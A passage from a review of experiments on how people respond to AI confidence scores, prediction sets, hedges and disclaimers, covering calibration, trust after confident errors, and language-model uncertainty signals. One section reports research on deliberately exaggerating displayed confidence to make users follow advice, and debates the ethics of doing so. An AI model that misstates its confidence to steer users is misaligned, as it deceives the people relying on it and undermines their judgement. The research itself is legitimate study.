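Unlike the fixed sets, the conformal sets varied in size with the model's uncertainty, but they were also smaller on average, so participants had fewer wrong answers to choose from. The benefit was greatest when the set contained a single label. In a follow-up on the emotion task, a less efficient procedure produced larger sets, and accuracy fell to 56.9%, mainly because fewer sets had just one label. People may therefore have gained more from a shorter list than from learning how uncertain the model was.

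The trial also had no group that saw the model's top answer with a confidence score, so it cannot show that sets are better than scores. An earlier study by Babbar, Bhatt and Weller did compare sets with single answers. But according to Cresswell and colleagues, its researchers picked the images by hand, partly to highlight cases where the single answer was wrong, and this invalidated the guarantee.

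Leaving out the model's ranking may also have lowered participants' accuracy. When a set contained more than one label, the screen did not show which one was the model's first choice. On the emotion task, that first choice was right 67.2% of the time, well above participants' accuracy with either kind of set.

### Whether people dislike uncertain advice

A company might worry that users will reject advice presented as uncertain. Earlier psychological research gives some basis for this, having found that people tend to assume confident advisers know more and often prefer advisers who give precise estimates. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, tested the idea in 12 studies with 17,615 people. Most participants predicted the results of sports matches, while others predicted deaths from COVID-19 or survey respondents' preferences. The advice came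 from a statistical model in ten of the studies and from a person in two.

Some participants saw only a best guess, such as that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice slightly more when it included the range, and in seven the difference was statistically significant. In the sports studies, the range typically made people about three percentage points more likely to choose the advice over their own prediction. In the largest of these, with 3,842 people, 33.1% chose the advice when it included the range, compared with 30.4% when it didn't.

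The effect was strongest when a person's own prediction fell outside the range. In the COVID-19 study, these people moved 56% of the way to the model's prediction when they saw the range and 49% when they did not. People whose prediction fell inside the range moved less when they saw it (37% against 43%), much like Holstein and colleagues' participants. A range seems to let people check their own estimate, as well as giving them a reason to believe the adviser.

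In the survey study, it made no difference whether the advice came with a 75% range or a wider 95% range. Both ranges described the same state of knowledge, and the 95% range was wider because it has to include the truth more often. People therefore had no reason to prefer one, so the result doesn't show that they ignore uncertainty. When Holstein and colleagues varied how uncertain the AI was, people relied on it much less when its uncertainty was high.

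Showing a reasonable amount of uncertainty seems unlikely to drive users away. Gaertig and Simmons caution that people may tolerate it less in medical decisions, and all their participants were Americans recruited online. In most of the studies, the extra willingness to follow advice that came with a range was helpful, because the advice was better than participants' own predictions and they still rejected it more often than not. But a range can also make poor advice more persuasive. In one study, the advice about baseball games was random and worse than participants' own predictions. They chose it 31.1% of the time when it was a bare number and 35.4% when it came with a 90% range.

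## What happens when the stated confidence is wrong

Neural networks often give confidence scores that are too high. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather model that forecasts rain with 90% probability on days when it rains only 70% of the time. The experiments with income predictions and house prices showed that people respond to confidence scores, so an inaccurate score could lead them to follow wrong advice or reject right advice, unless they notice the problem and allow for it.

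### Confidence that points the wrong way

In the logic-puzzle experiment by Fregosi and colleagues, 184 people had help from a scripted AI that was right on half of the 20 puzzles. People working alone in a pilot study got only about 26% right. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label matched the AI's accuracy, with high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one. On seven it was misleading, with high confidence in a wrong answer or low confidence in a right one, and on the other five it was medium.

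| | Label pointed the right way | Label pointed the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Rejecting right advice after a wrong answer, relative to taking it | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The 2-point gain is too small to distinguish from zero. Appropriate reliance is the share of all answers in which the person ended up right despite wrong advice, corrected a mistake after correct advice, or adjusted their confidence sensibly when they and the AI agreed. An answer doesn't count if the person agreed with correct advice and left their confidence rating unchanged, so 0.47 doesn't mean people misused the advice more than half the time.

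The last two rows are odds ratios. A value above 1 means that the harmful response was more common than the helpful one. The largest by far is 6.29, for right advice with a low-confidence label, which people usually rejected. Confident wrong advice did less damage, since people who had already found the right answer kept it more often than not. This may be because people who have solved a hard puzzle know that their answer is right.

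Participants rated the advice as slightly less useful when the confidence label was misleading (2.09 against 2.21 on a four-point scale), and Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people sensed the mismatch. A simpler explanation is that participants took the labels at face value. Their ratings depended much more on whether the label was high (2.48) or low (1.87), and trusting high labels and distrusting low ones would produce the same pattern of errors even if nobody noticed a mismatch.

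The experiment compared helpful labels with misleading ones, rather than calibrated scores with miscalibrated ones. On the seven misleading puzzles, the labels were backwards, which is worse than ordinary overconfidence because an overconfident AI is usually still more confident when it is right. The experiment also had no condition without confidence labels, so it cannot show whether misleading labels are worse than none, or how much the good ones helped. The helpful and misleading labels were also on different puzzles, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the gap.

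### Scores that are too high or too low throughout

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a more ordinary error, in which the AI's stated confidence is somewhat too low or too high. Participants judged whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right about 65% of the time, and the simulated AI was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 80% for a third. Everyone did ten practice tasks, answered questions about the AI, and then did 30 more tasks.

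Few people noticed when the AI's confidence scores were wrong. When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 29% of people who used the underconfident AI and 26% of those who used the overconfident one answered correctly, which is no better than guessing. Most thought the AI was well calibrated. They had received no feedback on their answers, so they could judge the AI only by how often it agreed with them.

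In a second experiment, the researchers told 126 new participants which kind of AI they had. The participants also learned after each practice task whether they had been right, and saw the AI's overall accuracy at the end of the practice.

| Average confidence shown | Told about calibration and given feedback? | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
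| 60% (too low) | No | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | No | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | No | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60% (too low) | Yes | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (accurate) | Yes | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | Yes | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

The figures for not switching to right advice are high partly because they include people who already had the right answer, so only the differences between groups are informative. Without the extra information, the AI's overconfidence led people to accept more wrong advice, and its underconfidence led them to pass up more right advice. An error of ten percentage points in the confidence score, in either direction, lowered accuracy by about five points.

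Telling participants about the miscalibration helped them recognise it but did not improve their decisions. About three quarters now described the miscalibrated AI correctly. Users of the overconfident AI followed less of its wrong advice but also less of its right advice, and their gain in accuracy hardly changed. Users of the underconfident AI had learned that it was better than its scores suggested, yet their trust in its predictions fell from 5.0 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale. They seem to have treated a badly calibrated score as a sign of a bad AI, although the AI's accuracy was 70% in every group.

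The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right only 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, but the gap for the AI in the experiment was 10. A participant who subtracted 20 points from every score would have trusted the AI too little. The experiment can't separate the effect of the warning from that of the feedback, and the ten practice tasks gave people little to learn from, since the overconfident AI made three errors when its scores implied two.

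### Learning to correct the score

With more practice, people might work out for themselves what an AI's confidence really means. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people, who each completed 50 trials. In each trial, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw which colour the AI said had the most dots and how confident it was, to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was right, immediately found out, and earned a cent for each correct judgement.

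The numbers of dots were equal, so looking harder didn't help. The AI was right half the time, and people could beat chance only by learning how its confidence related to its accuracy. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the AI. In the standard version, confidence was typically about 73% for right answers and 27% for wrong ones. The overconfident version raised both figures, to about 88% and 50%, and the underconfident version lowered both, to about 50% and 12%. The reverse version gave high confidence to wrong answers and low confidence to right ones.

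| Version | Correct judgements, trials 1–10 | Correct judgements, trials 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reverse | 42% | 69% |

Participants with the overconfident AI started close to chance because they believed 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials. By the end they believed only 19% and did as well as the standard group.

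#### A model of the learning

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula that turns the AI's stated confidence *c* into the participant's own estimate *v* of the chance that the AI is right:

log [ *v* / (1 − *v*) ] = *b* + *w* × log [ *c* / (1 − *c*) ]

The quantity in square brackets is the odds, and its logarithm is zero at 50% confidence, positive above that and negative below. The parameter *b* is baseline trust, and raising it makes the person more inclined to believe the AI at every level of confidence. The parameter *w* is sensitivity to confidence. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes every score at face value, someone with *w* = 0 ignores the scores, and someone with a negative *w* trusts the AI less when its stated confidence is higher.

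After each trial, the person compares the outcome *g* (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) with what they expected, and adjusts both parameters:

new *b* = *b* + *α_b* × (*g* − *v*)

new *w* = *w* + *α_w* × (*g* − *v*) × log [ *c* / (1 − *c*) ]

The learning rates *α_b* and *α_w* set the size of the adjustments and can differ depending on whether the AI was right or wrong on a trial.

The average participant began with *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. Suppose such a person sees the overconfident AI give an answer with 90% confidence. The log odds of 90% are 2.20, so the right-hand side is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, which corresponds to a belief of 89%. The AI turns out to be wrong, and *g* − *v* is −0.89. In this group, the average learning rates after an error were 0.46 for baseline trust and 0.05 for sensitivity:

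new *b* = 0.60 − 0.46 × 0.89 = 0.19

new *w* = 0.69 − 0.05 × 0.89 × 2.20 = 0.59

The next time the AI states 90% confidence, the person expects it to be right 82% of the time. When it states 50% confidence, they expect it to be right 55% of the time, down from 65%.

If that next answer is right, learning rates of 0.29 and 0.55 raise *b* slightly, to 0.24, and *w* much more, to 0.81. Confident errors therefore mainly lower trust in all the AI's answers, and confident correct answers mainly make the person's trust depend more on the stated confidence. By trial 50, average baseline trust in this group had fallen to −1.9 and sensitivity had risen to about 2.8. A person with those values gives an answer marked 50% only a 13% chance of being right, but is almost certain that one marked 90% is right.

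#### When high confidence means error

The reverse version was much harder to learn. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if at most 60% of their judgements over the last 20 trials were correct. In the reverse group 44% were non-learners, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Like everyone else, the non-learners began by assuming that higher confidence meant higher accuracy. By the end their sensitivity was close to zero, so they had mostly stopped using the score without discovering that higher confidence meant lower accuracy. The learners reached an average sensitivity of −2.15.

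In the model, learners adjusted their sensitivity about 30 times as fast as non-learners after the AI's errors. This gap describes the difference between the groups more than it explains it, because the researchers used the same judgements to sort people into groups and to estimate their learning rates.

#### Why learning may be harder outside the laboratory

The scores in this experiment were unusually informative. Someone who knew exactly how the AI produced them could have judged correctly 97% of the time. The published settings imply that even in the standard version, an answer marked 60% was right about 96% of the time, so this version was not calibrated in the usual sense either. Scores from real systems separate right answers from wrong ones far less clearly, and users need many more cases to learn what they mean. Participants also had no opinion of their own to rely on instead. In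 Li and colleagues' experiment, people who came to distrust the AI could rely on their own reading of the photograph, and many apparently did.

Feedback was also immediate, which is rare in practice. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows how much feedback matters. In four experiments, people answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed some of them with an assistant, and could then change their answers. The assistant was usually a language model instructed to argue for either right or wrong answers. When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently right model persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people showed no sign of having learned which model to trust.

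These conversations did not involve confidence scores, but users need the same information about who was right to learn to correct a score. Jones and colleagues list several reasons why users seldom get it. People tend to ask AI about things they don't know, which makes errors hard for them to spot. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on much more than the advice. Some questions, such as those about history or personal relationships, never get a definite answer.

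### Loss of trust after confident errors

Even with feedback, a few confident errors can affect how people use an AI long after its confidence scores have become reliable again. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with an AI's answer and its stated confidence. They decided whether each answer was right, bet up to ten cents on that decision, and then learned the truth. The questions were about invented facts, such as a painting found in a hidden vault, so nobody could look up the answers.

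For the control group, the stated confidence was a good guide throughout. A second group had ten normal questions, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70% or more, then 45 normal questions. A third group had the same sequence, but with five right answers with confidence of 40% or less in place of the confident errors.

The control group bet seven cents on average, and the group that saw confident errors bet five. A separate analysis compared each person's bets before and after the errors and found a drop of 1.4 cents. Bets fell less after the underconfident answers, but the difference in earnings was smaller. After the fifteenth question, the control group earned 5.2 cents per question, people who had seen underconfident answers 4.2, and people who had seen confident errors 4.0.

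In a further experiment, the researchers varied the number of confident errors from one to nine. A single error had no statistically significant effect on bets, but three did. People who saw nine errors correctly judged whether the AI was right 72% of the time up to question 40 and 84% of the time after that, while their average bet rose only from 5.6 to 5.8 cents. They relearned how to interpret the confidence scores faster than they became willing to bet on them again. Confident errors in one subject also reduced bets in another. When the errors were all in mathematics, for example, people bet less on trivia questions too, though the drop was smaller than in mathematics.

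The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because a participant who was certain that an answer was wrong could also bet ten cents. A low bet shows that someone is unsure whether the AI is right, which is close to a loss of trust in its confidence score. Some caution was also reasonable, because a person who had just seen five confident errors in a row couldn't know that the next 45 questions would be normal.

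Lost trust matters because it leads people to reject good advice. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) asked 20 doctors to use a simulated AI to diagnose patients and to rate their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each case. When their trust was low, doctors rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 40% otherwise. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. The study didn't assign doctors to high or low trust, so these figures may partly reflect differences between doctors or between cases.

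Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to counteract low trust. Whenever a user's trust rating fell below 5, the software added a few sentences supporting the AI's answer. This made users less likely to reject correct advice, and the benefit was greatest with an overconfident AI that helped people answer science questions. Showing the same explanations in every case worked less well. But the approach depends on users reporting their trust after every decision, and the researchers could not estimate trust accurately enough from behaviour alone.

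### Deliberately exaggerated confidence

If people do not use accurate scores well, a developer could try showing them inaccurate ones. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that exaggerating confidence can make people's final answers more accurate. They first collected thousands of responses to advice and trained a model to predict when people change their answers and by how much. They then used that model to find the distortion of the scores that should lead to the best final answers. The distortion has a simple form:

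log odds shown = *α* × original log odds + *β*

The original log odds are those of the answer the AI recommends, so its recommendation never changes. The multiplier *α* stretches the differences between scores, and *β* raises all the scores. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, for example, a score of 60% becomes 80%, and 90% becomes 96%.

The researchers tested the method on dating paintings, recognising cities, detecting sarcasm and predicting incomes. The advice presented as coming from an AI was the average answer of earlier participants, and its scores were roughly calibrated before the researchers exaggerated them. Exaggerated scores improved accuracy on nearly all the tasks, especially for paintings and cities. In a follow-up with British participants, the exaggerated scores raised final accuracy by 8.5 percentage points for paintings and 1.7 for cities compared with the original scores.

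People would have done better on these tasks if they had followed the advice more often, so almost anything that made them more willing to follow it would have helped. For paintings, people alone were right 64% of the time and the advice was right 90% of the time, but in the initial data people who saw the advice were right only 76% of the time. Li and colleagues also used photographs of cities, but their AI was only about five points more accurate than people, and overconfidence reduced the benefit of its advice.

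The same exaggerated confidence scores can help one user and harm another. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a physician made 700 right decisions alone, 780 by always following the triage aid, and 820 by following it only when it showed 90%. A very cautious physician might follow the aid only when it shows 95% or higher. With accurate scores, she would never follow it and would make 700 right decisions. If the aid showed 96% instead of 90%, and 80% instead of 60%, she would follow it only at 96% and make 820. A colleague who follows the aid whenever it shows 75% or higher would make 820 right decisions with accurate scores, but with the exaggerated scores he would always follow it and make 780.

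The benefit may also fade, as Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge, because people might adapt to the distorted scores over time. Their participants got no feedback on individual questions. The distortion has the same mathematical form as the correction in Li and Steyvers's model, so it is the kind of error that people can learn to undo. A user who discovers that every score is too high may discount them or lose trust in the AI altogether. Dhuliawala and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and the benefits of exaggeration, partly because the earlier study did not track the effects of exaggeration over time.

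#### Adjusting for how people weigh probabilities

Nizri and colleagues also changed the displayed numbers, but their aim was for users to act as if they had understood the true ones. They drew on prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, according to which people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low probabilities as higher. The theory describes this with a weighting function:

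perceived probability = *p^γ* / ( *p^γ* + (1 − *p*)*^γ* )^(1/*γ*)

With *γ* = 0.71, a figure from a survey of Americans, people treat a stated 90% as about 79% and a stated 10% as about 17%. The researchers calibrated a model and then applied an approximate inverse of this function to its output, raising high probabilities and lowering low ones before anyone saw them.

In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In another, 175 people acted as loan officers. Calibrating the model and then adjusting its probabilities made people's choices follow its predictions significantly more closely, while calibration alone made almost no difference. Neither change made much difference to how much trust people said they had.

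The main results do not show whether people cancelled on the right days or approved the right loans. The adjustment also uses one value of *γ* for everyone, so someone who already takes probabilities at face value would read the adjusted numbers as too extreme.

#### The objection that this misleads users

Both methods show people numbers that the designers know are inaccurate. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the AI in their experiments could mislead users, and say their methods are not currently suitable for practical use. They present the work as evidence that developers should consider how people respond to advice. Fregosi and colleagues reply that exaggeration might be a useful nudge in simple settings, but that in high-stakes or demanding work it could lead people to follow advice that is confidently stated but wrong.

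Li and colleagues ask whether regulators should allow even well-meant changes to confidence scores, since the same technique could push users into choices that harm them. A company that wants customers to rely on its product has a reason to report higher scores, and users without feedback would be unlikely to notice.

An exaggerated score can also lead to the wrong decision when some mistakes are much worse than others. If a triage aid recommends sending a patient home and shows 96% confidence when the accurate figure is 90%, it makes a 10% chance of a mistake look like 4%. A physician might reasonably send the patient home at a 4% risk but order another test at 10%.

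## Uncertainty expressed in words by language models

Developers can show users the probability that a classifier produces with each prediction. A language model's answer to a medical question, however, may contain a dozen claims in fluent prose, with no indication of how likely each one is to be right. Developers can estimate that likelihood in several ways and show it as a number, a colour or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but".

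### Four ways to obtain a model's confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the *token probabilities* of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but only in those exact words. Suppose a physician asks when to repeat a blood test, and the model gives "in two weeks" a probability of 40%, "after 14 days" 35% and "in four weeks" 25%. If it writes "in two weeks", that answer's probability is 40%, although the two answers that give the same advice have a combined probability of 75%. Companies also often keep token probabilities private.

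*Agreement among repeated answers* avoids the problem of wording. A developer asks the model the same question several times and counts how many of the new answers match the original. In the blood-test example, about three quarters would match, if the software counts "14 days" and "two weeks" as the same answer. The method takes extra computation. It also measures only consistency, so a mistake that the model makes every time gets a perfect score.

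A *stated percentage* is the easiest signal to get. The developer asks the model how likely its answer is to be right, either with the answer or in a second request. This works with any model, but the percentage is itself generated text and may only imitate how people write about confidence.

Language models often use *hedging words* such as "probably" without being asked to. These words are less precise than a number, and *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work that found them poorly matched to the models' accuracy.

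### How well the signals match correctness

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) compared three of these signals on 99 trivia questions. The table gives the chance that a signal is higher for a randomly chosen right answer than for a randomly chosen wrong one. A signal no better than chance would score 50%.

| Signal | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
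|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated with the answer | 95.6% | 93.7% |
| Percentage from a second request | 92.0% | 95.9% |
| Agreement with three repeated answers | 76.5% | 79.0% |

Agreement between repeated answers did worst, partly because the models repeated their mistakes. All three repeats matched the wrong answer for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. With so few errors, the exact figures are uncertain.

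The stated percentages also depended on how the researchers asked. When they reworded the second request, or asked for the chance of being wrong instead, the percentage for the same answer moved by four to eight points on average. These changes moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold. Software that hid every answer below 80% would therefore hide different answers depending on the wording of a request that users never see.

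Trivia questions have short, settled answers, and the signals can be much weaker on other tasks. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a puzzle in which an AI has to find the piece a person describes among 24 similar ones. The AI chose the right piece 53% of the time, while its token probabilities averaged 97%. Asking the model to divide its belief among the candidate pieces reduced the calibration error from 0.44 to 0.15, but this signal was higher for a right choice than for a wrong one only 65% of the time. It changed with vague instructions but hardly at all when confusingly similar pieces were present, although those pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50%.

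The same model can also express different levels of confidence in words and in numbers. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B, a small open model, 300 stories that left a question unsettled. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, but not the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue one. When the model could write either "is" or "might be", it was wrongly definite in 14% of cases. When it could answer "I don't know", it was wrongly definite in 27%. Asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it gave the top score in 80%.

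Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that numerical scores are especially unreliable. But they asked the model for a score without first asking for an answer, so it could have given a 5 because it was certain that the question was unsettled. Their attempt to change the model's behaviour is stronger evidence that its scores work differently from its verbal expressions of uncertainty. They amplified 20 internal features associated with words like "might". This corrected 32 of 34 wrongly definite sentences and 30 of 82 cases in which the model should have answered "I don't know", but only one of 241 top scores.

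### Whether the wording matches the model's confidence

A hedge can mislead because the model's internal confidence is wrong, or because the wording does not match that confidence. Gani and colleagues studied this mismatch in models that write out long reasoning. For each step, they estimated the model's internal confidence, *C*, and had another language model rate how decisive the wording was, *D*. Both run from 0 to 1.

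faithfulness of a step = 1 − | *D* − *C* |

If a step reads "this is clearly a bacterial infection" (*D* = 0.95) and the internal confidence is 0.60, its faithfulness is 0.65. The measure does not account for whether the step is true, so a false step scores well if the model is confident in it and words it confidently.

For the two models that Gani and colleagues tested most fully, average scores on different sets of questions ranged from about 0.65 to 0.79, so the wording and the internal confidence typically differed by 0.2 to 0.35. But the result depended heavily on how the researchers estimated internal confidence. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with an estimate from token probabilities but only 0.10 with one based on writing each step again ten times, so a model may have no single internal confidence for its words to match.

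Training a model to reason at length can make it sound doubtful without much change in its internal confidence. After such training, Qwen2.5-7B's decisiveness on graduate-level science questions fell from 0.96 to 0.58, while its token-based confidence fell only from 0.91 to 0.82. The trained models wrote more hesitations and self-corrections, which a user could easily mistake for a warning. Prompts asking models to word their confidence accurately barely changed average faithfulness.

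Other models often don't express their uncertainty. In the puzzle task, Poelitz and colleagues found that three OpenAI models asked for clarification after only 3.5% to 16.7% of instructions, and often just repeated the person's vague description of the piece.

### What readers take the words to mean

Readers can interpret even well-chosen words differently. One physician might read "likely" as 60% and another as 85%. If both act only on advice that is at least 75% certain, the same sentence will lead them to different decisions. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people differ widely in what they consider "very confident". The decisiveness ratings that Gani and colleagues used are based on typical human readings, so wording that is faithful by that measure could still mislead someone who reads it differently.

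Percentages are more precise than words, but people may disagree about what they are percentages of. Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users about a chatbot that displayed its confidence. Some took the figure as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its answer, so she would not need to. Several switched between interpretations during their interview.

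Readers also infer confidence from text that contains no hedges. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers after reading the models' explanations. With ordinary explanations, people overestimated the models' accuracy, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' confidence did. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

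When Steyvers and colleagues adjusted the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people estimated more accurately whether its answers were correct and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This improvement in discrimination was in people's judgements of the answers rather than in their decisions to follow them.

### "I'm not sure, but..."

Hedges could make people less likely to follow a model's answers in general, or could lead them to reject more of the wrong ones in particular. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of hedges with 404 participants, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any sources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which were right for four of the questions. In two groups, a random half of these answers opened with a hedge, which was first-person in one group (such as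 "I'm not sure, but it seems") and impersonal in the other (such as "It's not clear, but it seems").

| Group | Confidence in the AI's answers (1–5) | Same answer as the AI | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 3.95 | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 3.66 | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 3.80 | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | – | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered people's confidence in the AI and their agreement with it, and raised their accuracy. Impersonal hedges had effects in the same direction, but these were not statistically significant, and the two kinds of hedge did not differ significantly on any of these measures. They differed most clearly in people's willingness to use the system, which was 2.91 out of 5 with first-person hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. Participants more often attributed first-person hedges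 to the AI's own limitations, and impersonal ones to conflicting information or a hard question.

Since accuracy rose, the participants must have become better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers in particular. A general fall in reliance would not have raised accuracy, because when an AI is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions, people who follow its right and wrong answers less often by the same amount lose as many right answers as they gain. However, the hedges were random, so participants could not have used them to tell which answers were wrong.

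The most likely explanation is that the hedges made people check more. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of the others. They also seem to have become more careful in general. When the AI was wrong and did not hedge, they were right 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw a hedge. But people without the AI were right 64.7% of the time on those questions.

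Randomly placed hedges would be less useful with a more accurate system. In the first-person group, participants' accuracy was 8.4 points higher on hedged than on unhedged answers when the AI was wrong, but 3.0 points lower when it was right. If those differences held elsewhere, random hedging would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. For impersonal hedges, the gain was 15.2 points and the loss 11.7, which puts the threshold at about 57%. These are rough estimates from an exploratory analysis.

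Hedges should help more if they appear mainly on wrong answers. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who judged recorded moves from the puzzle task. One group could see the AI's board, and the others had only its messages. Without the board, people who read the original messages accepted 78% of the AI's wrong moves and could not tell right moves from wrong ones. Another group without the board read messages that all included a precise description of the chosen piece, with a hedge added only when the move was wrong. They accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones.

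That is much better discrimination, but the researchers produced it by using their knowledge of which moves were wrong. When they placed the hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which identified errors in these moves barely better than chance, people deferred to the hedges but did not make better decisions.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested three other ways to make people more careful. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone, saw advice written by GPT-4o, and answered again. The advice was equally often good and bad. One group saw it unaltered, and each of the other groups saw one of these changes:

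- a disclaimer after every piece of advice, reminding people to verify it
- red or pink highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability
- an argument for the answer that left out the answer itself

The results for the LSAT questions can be expressed in Schemmer and colleagues' two measures, how often people take right advice and how often they resist wrong advice. If the two rates added up to 100%, people would have followed right and wrong advice equally often.

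| Version | Took right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered advice | 66% | 44% | 110% |
| Disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 127% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 114% |
| Answer left out | 58% | 63% | 121% |

Highlighting mostly reduced reliance in general, since people followed wrong advice 18 points less often but also followed right advice 14 points less often. Leaving out the answer also reduced over-reliance, but its effect on discrimination was not statistically significant. Only the disclaimer significantly improved appropriate reliance (p = 0.04), measured as the rate of following right advice divided by the rate of following wrong advice.

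The disclaimer was the same on right and wrong advice, so it could have helped only by prompting people to think harder. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from two questions, and Bo and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for their number. The disclaimer also did not significantly help people tell right advice from wrong on the jars.

None of the changes did so on the jars. Leaving out the answer there meant that people had to finish the calculation themselves. The share who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%, while the share who ignored unhelpful advice rose from 15% to 43%. These shifts almost entirely reflect a general fall in reliance on the advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after making the wrong choice about whether to follow the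 advice than after making the right one.

### Percentages, labels and sentences

Warren and colleagues compared several formats in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw a screenshot of one question and a chatbot's answer, which was randomly right or wrong. The question was about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Below the answer, some people saw a label reading "high" or "low" confidence, the same label in a more prominent bubble, or a percentage (85% or 30%). Others saw icons for the chatbot's sources, alone or with a sentence in the answer that suggested agreement or doubt. A control group saw only the answer.

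Across the formats that stated confidence, people rated high-confidence answers 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence ones 3.62. This small difference did not vary significantly with the format or with whether the answer was right. Plain labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages, but the format made no significant difference to trust once people learned whether the answer was right.

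The experiment shows a slight general shift in people's impressions, but no sign that they became better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. It could not show much about this ability, because the stated confidence was unrelated to correctness. It also did not measure reliance, because nobody had to act on an answer. The sentences always appeared with source icons, so their own effect is hard to isolate.

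People were initially poor at spotting errors. On average, they rated wrong answers 3.63 for accuracy and right ones 3.78, even though the wrong answers included watering a snake plant every day and starting the drug at five times the usual dose.

### Marking uncertainty within an answer

Separate confidence scores for each claim in a long answer could show the reader which parts to check, if false claims got lower scores. A single score for the whole answer cannot do this. Meyer and colleagues had DeepSeek Flash write 100 claims about people's lives and state its confidence in each. Its average confidence was 92% for claims that Wikipedia supported and 83% for those it contradicted. But Wikipedia contradicted only five claims, and the model stated at least 90% confidence in one of them.

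Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested how finely to mark uncertainty in an answer. They randomly assigned 192 people to four groups of 48 and asked them eight medical questions similar to Kim and colleagues'. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a percentage for each. The fourth saw the answer with its less probable words shaded red.

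| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
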